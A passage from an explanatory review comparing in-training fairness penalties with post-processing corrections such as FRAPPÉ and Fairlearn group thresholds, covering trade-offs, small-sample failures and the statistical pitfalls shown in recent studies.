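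The proof does not cover neural networks, so Ţifrea and colleagues tested them with three existing penalties. They used MinDiff for equal opportunity, Cho and colleagues' kernel method for demographic parity, and the HGR correlation for equalized odds. FRAPPÉ's corrections were often simple linear models, while the networks had three layers. Training the networks with the penalty and correcting them with FRAPPÉ gave similar trade-offs between error and fairness on all the data sets. On Adult, FRAPPÉ reduced the time needed to trace the whole trade-off from 85 minutes to 12 for MinDiff and from 113 minutes to 15 for the kernel method.

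FRAPPÉ had a clear advantage when few records included the sensitive attribute S. When only 0.1% of the Adult training records (fewer than 50 people) included S, training with MinDiff did no better than giving randomly chosen people the favourable decision. The network overfitted the penalty, and stopping training early to prevent this made it worse at predicting income. FRAPPÉ's separate correction still worked because the original model had already learned to predict income from all the records.

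Lipton and colleagues' criticism also applies to the correction. Ţifrea and colleagues found that, among people of the same sex in the Adult dataset, the correction was strongly correlated with the marital status and relationship features. They see this as an advantage because these features help predict income and a simple adjustment by group cannot use them. It also means that two women with the same original score can receive different corrections because one is married.

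Ideas have moved in the opposite direction as well. Buyl and colleagues based their projection penalty on earlier post-processing methods.

### Tests of the dispute in 2025 and 2026

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) argues that methods which act during training typically achieve the best trade-off because they optimise accuracy and fairness together. For decisions on tabular data, this conflicts with both Cruz and Hardt's results and the derivation of the best rule. Joint optimisation helps only when thresholds on the available scores can't produce the same decisions.

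*FedFACT* (2025) describes the two approaches as complementary because training can remove bias from a representation, while post-processing adjusts the output with little computation. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) tested whether combining them works better than using either alone, using US census incomes and ENEM, data from Brazil's national school examination. The models trained with a fairness method until the fairness gap fell below a set level, such as 0.1 or 0.05 for demographic parity, and post-processing then adjusted their outputs. The combination sometimes did slightly better than either method alone, but its results generally lay between theirs.

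Thresholds can also fail for statistical reasons. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested the group thresholds from Fairlearn, a widely used toolkit, in eight evaluations that included lending, criminal justice, health care and education. The thresholds narrowed a model's parity gap in nine of 14 cases where it had exceeded 20 points, but widened it in three of four cases where it had been below five points. Two of the evaluations used the same law school data, so the cases are not all independent.

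Narla had fitted the thresholds to the records used for training. A flexible model's scores are usually more extreme for those records than for new people, so thresholds that equalise approval rates in training may not equalise them for new people. The gap was also the largest difference between any two groups, which a very small group can dominate by chance. Either fitting the thresholds to separate records or requiring a minimum group size turned all five failures among the large gaps into improvements. The toolkit's thresholds sometimes involve a random choice, which can decide whether the bank grants a loan to an applicant in the affected range of scores. The toolkit's results varied between otherwise identical runs until Narla fixed the random seed.
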